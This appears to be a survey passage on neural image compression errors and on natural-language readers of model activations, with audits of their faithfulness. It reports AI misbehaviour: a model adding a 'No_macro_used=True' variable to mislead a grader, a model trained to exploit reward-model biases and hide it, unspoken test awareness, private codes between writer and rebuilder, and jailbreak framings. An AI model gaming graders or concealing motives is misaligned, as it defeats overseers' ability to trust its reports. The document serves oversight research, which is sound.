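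Zhang and colleagues built a layered system whose base layer is a compressed form of an object detector's features. For human viewers, the system adds a small stream of colour information, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on ordinary pictures, supplies the missing detail. This saves bits because the generator can produce the usual look of brick or grass from its training, so the system doesn't have to send it. But someone using the resulting picture to investigate why the detector missed a pedestrian would see details that the detector never received, some of which the camera may not have recorded either.

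The JPEG committee published JPEG AI, an image format for general use, as an international standard in February 2025, according to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025). A neural encoder turns the picture into a code, which the format then quantises and compresses further. The resulting files can be ten times smaller than traditional JPEGs while keeping high image quality. The standard specifies three decoders of different complexity but not the encoder, which manufacturers can change. Its designers also want software to run vision tasks on the code without decoding it into a picture first.

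### Clean pictures with altered content

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, introduced the term "miscompression" for plausible reconstructions with the wrong content. They define it as a difference in meaning between an original image, or a detail of it, and its reconstruction after neural compression. Their test is whether a person would describe the relevant part of the two images differently.

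In Hofer and Böhme's main example, a photograph contains the number 2264-7668. After compression with the neural method HiFiC, the number reads 2254-7664. The digits are sharp, and Google's text recognition software read the same wrong number. Hofer and Böhme also saved the photograph as an ordinary JPEG of almost the same size, 158 kilobytes against 159. The JPEG's digits are hard to read, which discourages a viewer from relying on them.

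Traditional JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, and strong compression rounds the strengths of many fine patterns to zero. This leaves blur and visible block edges where detail was lost. The JPEG decoder contains no model of digits, so it can't replace a damaged 6 with a clean 5.

A neural decoder can produce a clear digit even when the code leaves the digit uncertain, and its training loss may encourage this. Suppose a pixel is black (0) if the digit is a 5 and white (1) if it is a 6, and the code leaves both equally likely. Under a squared-error loss, the decoder does best by outputting grey (0.5), which has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for black or white. The resulting blur shows the uncertainty. HiFiC also trains its decoder against a second network, which is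 trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. A grey blur doesn't look like a real digit, so this part of the training pushes the decoder to produce a clear 5 or a clear 6.

Hofer and Böhme compressed 552 images from three collections and looked for miscompressions by eye. They sorted what they found into three categories:

| Category | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or fine detail, usually weakened | Brake lights no longer lit; people missing from a park |
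| Geometry | Position, angle or size | A different profile of a face; a leaf that looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | Outlines | An 8 that becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights that become round |

They also flag any miscompression that affects a symbol, such as a letter, a traffic sign or a wedding ring, because a small change to a symbol can reverse its meaning. For example, a green arrow permits travel in one direction, while a round green light usually permits any direction.

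All five neural methods in the study produced miscompressions, though not in every image. Pictures of a single large object against a plain background were less affected. CDC, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, more often destroyed text visibly, so readers are less likely to be misled. The study was exploratory and does not estimate how common miscompressions are.

### Checking a reconstruction

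Testing with scrambled inputs can show that a decoder relies on guessing before anyone uses the system. Liang and colleagues' method would also work for pictures. A tester could place random numbers on signs and labels, compress and decode the images, and count how many digits change. This would give an error rate for unpredictable details, but it wouldn't identify the errors in a particular document or photograph.

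A second decoder can help with individual cases, since two decoders are likely to disagree where the code leaves room for guessing. It would have to learn to read the same vision tokens as the first, whereas PaddleOCR, in the experiment on random letters, read the page itself. If the second decoder were also trained on ordinary English, it might make the same guess as the first and write "14 days" as well. Training it on pages of random letters would give it much less basis for guessing. Like the independent evaluator for selected words and pixels, it should have no part in training the encoder.

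Repeating the reconstruction with the same decoder is a weaker test. Hofer and Böhme still found miscompressions when they changed the random noise that CDC starts from. JPEG AI's three decoders might also make the same mistake, because they were designed for the same code.

Forensic analysis can sometimes determine how a picture was processed. Bergmann and colleagues found that JPEG AI leaves slight correlations between colour channels, and that its quantisation helps to distinguish a compressed photograph from an AI-generated image, although detectors of generated images often mistake genuine JPEG AI photographs for fakes. An investigator can use these traces to recognise that a neural decoder produced the picture, but not to find which digits the decoder changed.

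Only comparison with the original can settle whether a particular detail is right. Before deleting the original, the sender can decode the new code, compare the result with the original, and store any important difference separately. For text, a program can make this comparison word by word. For pictures, it could read all visible numbers before and after compression. Once the original is gone, later rounds of compression will encode the decoder's guesses as if they were part of the original.

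Keeping the original gives up some of the memory saved by compression, but the original doesn't have to stay in the model's working memory. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) describes systems that keep documents and conversation histories in cheaper storage and retrieve them when needed. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude from their survey that, with the same amount of memory, methods that can recover discarded material outperform those that can't, especially on questions that depend on that material.

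Storing only the important parts of a picture saves more space, but someone has to know in advance which parts those are. In the investigation of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a bystander's photograph helped police identify a suspect in the crowd. According to Hofer and Böhme, the relevant part made up 0.2 per cent of the photograph's pixels.

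## Describing internal representations in words with trained readers

A decoder that rebuilds the input can show which details of a page or photograph the code may have kept. Overseers often want to know other things, such as whether the model represents the user as a beginner or the conversation as a possible test. To answer such questions, researchers have trained language models to describe in words another model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers inside the network at a given layer and input position.

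Two recent readers, the Predictive Concept Decoder and the natural language autoencoder, are themselves jointly trained encoder-decoder pairs. The weights of the model under study stay fixed while the reader is trained. The reader's encoder turns an activation into a code that people should be able to understand, either a short list of concepts or a few paragraphs of English. The decoder then uses this code to predict something researchers can check. The encoder and decoder can also develop a private code, so a fluent description may still mislead.

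### Answering questions from sixteen concepts

Earlier readers learned from questions with known answers. LatentQA gives activations to a copy of the model under study and trains the copy to answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes readers of this kind trained on about a million examples. Training takes little compute, at 10 processor-hours for a reader of Qwen3-8B, but someone has to know the answers in advance. Another problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that the reader may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. If a user wrote "my husband and I", a reader that recovers those words can answer that the user is married, whether or not the model had drawn that conclusion.

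Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained most of their reader without question-answer pairs. Their encoder has a list of 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and computes how strongly an activation points along each. It keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b),

where a is an activation of 4,096 numbers, W_enc contains the directions, b is a learned offset, and W_emb turns the 16 remaining strengths back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The decoder is a copy of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some additional trainable weights. It receives a′ and never the activation itself.

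To train the pair, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32 tokens, and the encoder received its activations at the second 16. The decoder then had to predict the last 16 tokens, one at a time, from the encoder's concepts and the tokens it had already predicted. The loss was

L = − Σₜ log p_D(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a₁, …, a₁₆)),

where sₜ is the t-th of the last 16 tokens, E is the encoder and p_D is the probability given by the decoder. Afterwards, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user.

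The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions. A powerful encoder that knew the question was "Is the user married?" could work out the answer and signal it with any concept, like the encoder that selected a comma to stand for a class. The list of concepts would then contain the answer but no evidence for it.

The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token. The decoder also receives each concept's strength, a continuous number, so information could leak through the strengths, as in a soft concept bottleneck.

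### How readable and how useful the concepts were

The concepts have no names at first. An automatic procedure collects passages in which a concept is strong and has a language model describe what those passages have in common. A second model uses the description to predict the concept's strength in new passages. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, averaged over 400 randomly chosen concepts.

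This score rose with the amount of training text but began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. Below 36 million tokens, the concepts scored higher than those of a sparse autoencoder, a more common tool that also picks a few directions from a long list but is trained to rebuild the activation. With more training, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 directions scored higher than the concepts. Huang and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. The scores of these autoencoders levelled off too, which suggests that the training goal caused the plateau. Predicting text may be too easy to keep improving the concepts.

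Many concepts also fell out of use, as codebook entries can. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. An extra loss term that nudges inactive concepts towards current activations kept over 90 per cent in use.

For the question-answering test, Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 attributes of users, such as employment and marital status, and tested it on two others, gender and age. With little training, it did worse than LatentQA, whose decoder receives the complete activations. With 36 million or more training tokens, the two were about equally accurate, so the restriction to 16 concepts reduced accuracy little on this task. When Huang and colleagues used the directions of a sparse autoencoder instead and trained only the decoder, accuracy was poor. Joint training therefore helped the decoder, although the sparse autoencoder's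 concepts were easier to describe.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy more on harder questions, because the top 16 concepts left out information that the activations contained. One test used requests that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful subject in 50 per cent of cases, and every other method did so in fewer than 30 per cent. For a more elaborate trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though the decoder had never trained without it.

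Each answer depends on a few concepts, so a person can look up their descriptions, but the descriptions can be misleading. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name was in the conversation. The decoder had apparently learned to use these concepts as signs of a male user, a meaning missing from their descriptions.

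Such labels are also weak corroboration for the decoder's answers. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself in refusing a harmful request. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in a lot of text. The match would be better evidence if the concept were rare in harmless requests.

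The case is stronger for a well-known arithmetic mistake, in which Llama says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is independent evidence that dates affect the answer.

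### Writing a description and rebuilding the activation from it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary English as the code. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their encoder, the "activation verbalizer" (more simply, the writer), is a language model that writes a description of an activation. Their decoder, the "activation reconstructor" (the rebuilder), tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

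Both start as copies of the model under study, though the rebuilder keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. To give the writer an activation, the program inserts it into a fixed prompt in place of a word's vector. Unlike vocabulary projection, which ranks single words, the writer can produce whole sentences. Training minimises the average squared error

L = E_h E_z ‖h − R(z)‖²,

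where h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is a description that the writer produced for it, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation.

The rebuilder learns by regression. For each description, the training program compares the rebuilt activation with the original and adjusts the rebuilder's weights to reduce the error. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward, because words are discrete and no gradient passes back through them. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the writer produce several descriptions of each activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The average is 0.30, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last one less likely. Each training step updates both models, and the writer's update treats the rebuilder as fixed.

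The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The writer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activation from the summary. During the later joint training, a penalty discourages the writer from moving too far from ordinary output. The summaries are Claude's guesses, so they may introduce biases, which the researchers did not study carefully. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted to the end of training.

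They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the trained pair reaches 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

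Variance explained, like probe accuracy, needs a baseline. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a rebuilder for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 when a rebuilder used descriptions from a writer with access to activations from the same 12 positions. A description could therefore earn much of the score by quoting the recent text. That writer copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Mossing also helped develop the original method.

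Other results suggest that the descriptions contain more than quotations. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so the text contained clues that Qwen3-8B could represent internally but couldn't put into its answers.

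### Finding a fault and an unspoken suspicion

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which it switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's reference to vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

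The early mentions made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in their original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful here, because the researchers could confirm the faulty data without relying on the writer.

The researchers had no such confirmation when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. This matters for safety evaluations because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and flagged the conversation if at least one description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never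 mentioned a test in its own words.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the flagged share was 16 per cent in a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in ordinary use. The comparison with ordinary use matters because the flagging rule can turn a low error rate per description into a much higher one per conversation. If one description in 200 wrongly mentioned a test, about 22 per cent of conversations would contain at least one such description.

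Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations, and the flagged share rose in all six evaluations they tried. It fell when they subtracted the vector. The fall is the more useful result, because the rise shows only that the writer can detect the concept once it has been added. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were within the range of chance.

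The percentages do not measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

The descriptions have also exposed reasoning about grading. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output did not mention this. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers also used the method during Opus 4.8's training and found apparent reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one.

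### Changing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should let a researcher change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and took the difference:

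Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then added this difference, scaled by a strength α, to the model's own activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

About half the time, the model completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Taking the difference cancels some of the rebuilder's errors, since they affect both versions. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

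The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula. Adding the resulting vector made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random vector. The edit didn't name a number, so it probably acted on how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers struggled to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

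### An auditing game with a hidden motive

To test whether the method helps with a complete investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to work out that the model's odd behaviours had a common cause, its knowledge of these biases.

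Anthropic reports that the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. When the auditor could search the invented documents directly, searching worked by itself and the natural language descriptions did not help further.

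The descriptions helped most when the auditor had no training data, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they considered the old rules too strict on reports that relied on it. This change could favour this kind of tool.

It is also unclear where the useful words came from. The writer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. Its descriptions sometimes named the study, although the writer's training text included no document about it. The activation may have contained this information, or it may only have prompted the writer to produce it from its own weights. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, but someone who needs to know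 what the model represented at a particular moment has to tell them apart.

### Hidden signals and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, then measuring how well the rebuilder still worked. Like the noise added to CycleGAN's maps, these changes would destroy signals hidden in the choice or order of words. Each change caused only a small drop in variance explained, and the drops did not grow during training.

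Removing contradictory statements did more harm, as did cutting each description to two or three sentences. Both changes discard content, so the researchers expected some harm and didn't treat it as clear evidence of a hidden code.

These tests can detect a code carried by the wording but not one carried by the claims. The writer's description might name a particular Korean king when the text mentions only his dynasty, and the rebuilder might learn to treat the king's name as a sign of the dynasty. Paraphrasing or translating the description would preserve the name. The researchers found that false claims related to the text contributed more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. A second rebuilder that had never trained on the writer's output would provide a stricter test. The rebuilder from the warm start might serve, though it could also do badly because it had less training.

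The descriptions often contain false details. In the rhyme example, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check individual claims against the text. Claims about the text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

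Anyone with the original text can catch these errors, but the text can't be used to catch a false claim about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. They followed this advice when studying why Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method that traces influences through the network supported this, and showed that the model's earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

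Rewarding accuracy directly also has drawbacks. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the writer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little increase in vagueness, but the writer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

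The quality of the prose declined steadily during training, since the loss doesn't reward good writing. Longer training can also make descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all measures improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions contained less information about how Qwen3-8B had solved mathematics problems and about a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that this information helped reconstruction too little to be kept in a short text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism in its title, and outside audits have since tested the descriptions further.

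### The cost of reading every token

For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The writer produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer conversations in full, and they rule out reading every token of a model's training run.

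Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average, which takes less compute than describing each activation. This works when the relevant information is spread across many tokens. In tests where Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, every activation in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal the invention, so averaging made detection easier until the averaging window became longer than the passage. With models trained to keep a secret word, the word showed up mainly at the first token of the reply, and wider averages hid it.

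People outside Anthropic can try the method on the website Neuronpedia, which offers trained readers for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Anthropic has also released the training code.

### Reading an input encoder instead

All these experiments used activations from language models processing text. None applied a Predictive Concept Decoder or a natural language autoencoder to the output of an image or audio encoder. The method should in principle work for these encoders too, because a vision token is also a vector that a rebuilder could try to recover from words, but several parts would have to change.

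The writer usually starts as a copy of the model under study, but an image encoder can't generate text. The natural substitute is the language model that receives the vision tokens, since it has already learned to use them. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found information about words in image tokens from the language model's first layer onward, which suggests that the tokens contain information such a writer could describe. The rebuilder would need to produce vectors in the encoder's format and, in a system like Qwen3-VL, also rebuild the features that bypass the input tokens.

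The warm start would need new examples, because a summary of the preceding text makes sense for a language model that reads from left to right but not for a vision token. A person or another model would have to write descriptions of patches in their surroundings. A description of the whole photograph would teach the writer to produce a caption, which could be correct without revealing anything about the token.

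Words may also be an inefficient way to encode some of the content. One sentence is enough to state that a traffic light is red, but describing the exact outline of a tree would take many. The squared error counts all differences between vectors, whether or not the decoder uses them, so the writer might use its limited space to describe texture and omit the light. At 500 tokens per description, the 256 vision tokens of a single tile would produce 128,000 tokens of text. Skipping the vision tokens that carry no image content would reduce this total somewhat.

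A reader would also need to be retrained when the encoder changes substantially. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a reader works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. An encoder retrained from a different random start is a harder case, because it may use a different convention, as Krojer and colleagues' connecting networks did.

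A researcher could test such a reader on the street photograph by changing "red light" to "green light" in the description, rebuilding the representation from each description, and adding the difference to the vision tokens. The model's answer about the light should change to "green", while its answers about the cars and the pedestrians should stay the same.

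## Testing whether those descriptions are true

The description that a natural language autoencoder writes could lead the rebuilder to the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does, much as a serial number can identify a car without showing whether its brakes work. Yet Anthropic's announcement of the method defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

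### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld develop this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description of a state that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. Their argument has five steps:

1. The score rewards a description only for bringing the rebuilt activation close to the original.
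2. To do that, the description has to pick out the right activation. Mentioning "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough.
3. The claim about softening bad news says what the state does. If the rebuilder doesn't need this claim, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. If the claim does affect the rebuilt vector, the score depends on where the wording moves the vector, whether or not the claim is true.
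4. A false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, can therefore score as well as the true one if it leads to an equally close vector.
5. A high score is thus evidence that the description picks out the activation, but not that it correctly states what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) derives the same gap by comparing two tasks. In training, the rebuilder gets one description and has to recover one activation. An overseer has to choose between a true and a false description of the same activation, and nothing in training prepares the describer or the rebuilder for that choice.

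An early result fits this argument. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), Chalnev independently proposed a reader of the same kind. According to Denamganaï, its descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the reader, and Chalnev took the retrieval rate mainly as confirmation that the training cycle worked. Chalnev calls the descriptions very lossy and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

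Denamganaï also cites a more direct test by Zhang and Turner, who varied only the example descriptions in the warm start. When a reader started from implausible examples, its reconstructions explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary reader. The scores were this close even though a judge model rated only 0.7 per cent of the first reader's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the ordinary reader's. The judge's reliability is uncertain.

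Defenders of the method can point to the editing experiments, in which replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed a rhyme and replacing "reward" with "penalty" made odd numbers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but note that the evidence came from changing the model's state and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment revealed a belief, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way. Still, they concede that researchers can test a claim about what a state does if the claim predicts a change in behaviour.

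Defenders can also answer that the score responds to truth, because removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. The critics reply that removing false claims related to the text also did more harm than removing false claims unrelated to it, as we would expect if the score tracked closeness to the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed only claims about the text, so their result doesn't show whether the score responds to the truth of claims about the model's reasoning.

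Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to confirm by other means what the descriptions suggest. Šekrst and Geld consider this good advice but hard to follow where it matters most. If a production model has a hidden objective, nobody has a known answer to compare the description with. Even the steering experiments on test awareness show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts could have produced the same results. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose that users list claims about a state's purpose separately and treat them as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

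### Choosing between two accounts of one activation

Denamganaï measured the gap on a released reader for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reader's own rebuilder as the judge. For each of 40 conversations, the rebuilder turned the original description and up to eight alternatives into vectors. The description whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the real activation won. The rebuilder has an advantage over a human judge because it was trained with the writer and can compare each description with the activation itself.

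The original description won all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations. Another language model then wrote alternatives that changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. The original won only 60.2 per cent of the comparisons with these alternatives. The 95 per cent interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

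The rebuilt vectors were initially about 22 degrees away from the real activations. Making one claim false increased this error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2 per cent score may understate what the rebuilder can do, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If an original claim was false, both accounts are wrong and even a perfect judge can only guess. A perfect judge would score about 60 per cent if only a fifth of the original claims were true. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading the conversation.

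Denamganaï also looked for a private code by having an outside model reword the descriptions. The median rewrite moved the rebuilt vector by 2.1 per cent of the distance to the vector rebuilt from another conversation's description, so the encoder and decoder did not depend much on the original wording. About 5 per cent of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and there was no way to tell from the text which ones would. Like the earlier paraphrasing tests, this one could not detect a code carried by false claims.

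### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a released reader for the same model claim by claim. For each claim, a language model changes it to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description alone. The rebuilder then produces a vector from each version, and the auditor compares their scores. The score is

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f),

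where h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt vector, and f is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and activations that don't belong together. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The effect of a claim c in a description z is

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c changed).

Suppose a description that mentions a lawyer in Boston scores 0.84, and changing "Boston" to "Denver" lowers the score to 0.835. The effect is 0.005, so the reconstruction hardly depends on the city.

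On ordinary web text, the descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims and found an effect above 0.05 for about 32 of them (2.1 per cent). The share was 4.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10.

Dingeto calls these figures a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method recovered the topic only 28 per cent of the time. If the audit caught the same share of the claims that mattered, the true figure would be about 7.5 per cent rather than 2.1. This estimate is rough because the control tested for a topic rather than the details examined in the audit. A description may also imply the same fact in several places, so changing one of them has little effect.

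Careless editing creates the opposite error. One language model that Dingeto tried made clean edits only 68.4 per cent of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text. This made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times as large. The model used for the audit made clean edits 99.3 per cent of the time.

To find out what the reconstruction did depend on, Dingeto altered whole descriptions:

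| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Nearly all of the score depended on the content words taken together, but changing one specific claim rarely made much difference to it. Dingeto concludes that the rebuilder uses the gist of the description. The activation may have contained few of the details. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from it only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the general topic. A writer that must produce several specific sentences from such an activation will invent some of them, much as DeepSeek-OCR's decoder did with blurred words.

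### Private codes in invented stories

With real text, nobody knows everything an activation contains, so Dingeto trained small models on stories generated from templates. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where the activation is taken, and an activity and an ending after it. The writer has to describe all five, but the activation cannot contain the last two because the model has not read them yet.

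In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94 although most of it was wrong:

| Word in the description | Correct word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The rebuilder relied on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly used the one true word. The word with the largest effect named an activity that the model had not yet encountered. The writer and rebuilder used these words as a private code, in which "paint" carried information about the activation that had nothing to do with painting.

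Such codes arose in all five runs with standard training. In the affected parts of the description, the share of claims that the rebuilder relied on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. The reconstruction loss was enough to produce these codes without any reward for secrecy, as the cycle loss had been in CycleGAN.

Dingeto then replaced the rebuilder with a second, independent one that plays the same role as EVAL-X. In the parts of the description that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new rebuilder still relied on true claims, which a rebuilder that was simply worse at its task would also have lost. The loss was therefore specific to the false words, whose private meaning the new rebuilder had never learned. Dingeto got nearly the same result with a third rebuilder trained on differently worded sentences.

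These results do not establish that the released readers use such codes. In the audit of the Qwen reader, few individual claims affected the score, so a code carried by single false details could account for little of it. However, Dingeto did not report swapping in an independent rebuilder for that reader, and a test that changes one claim at a time could miss a code spread over many claims.

Three attempted remedies also failed. When Dingeto rewarded the writer for claims that affected the reconstruction, the writer raised its reward by rearranging sentences, without making more of its individual claims affect the reconstruction. Sampling five descriptions and keeping the one a judge considered most truthful lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent. Training the model under study to move its activations closer to their reconstructions erased content, so that even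 newly fitted probes could no longer find it.

### Training the model to keep content readable

Dingeto's own proposal changes the model under study instead of the reader. In RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), a developer chooses some content in advance, for example whether certain words occurred recently in the text. During training, small linear predictors try to read this content from the model's activations, and the model shares the penalty for their mistakes:

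min over θ and φ of L_LM(θ) + w L_φ(h(θ), y).

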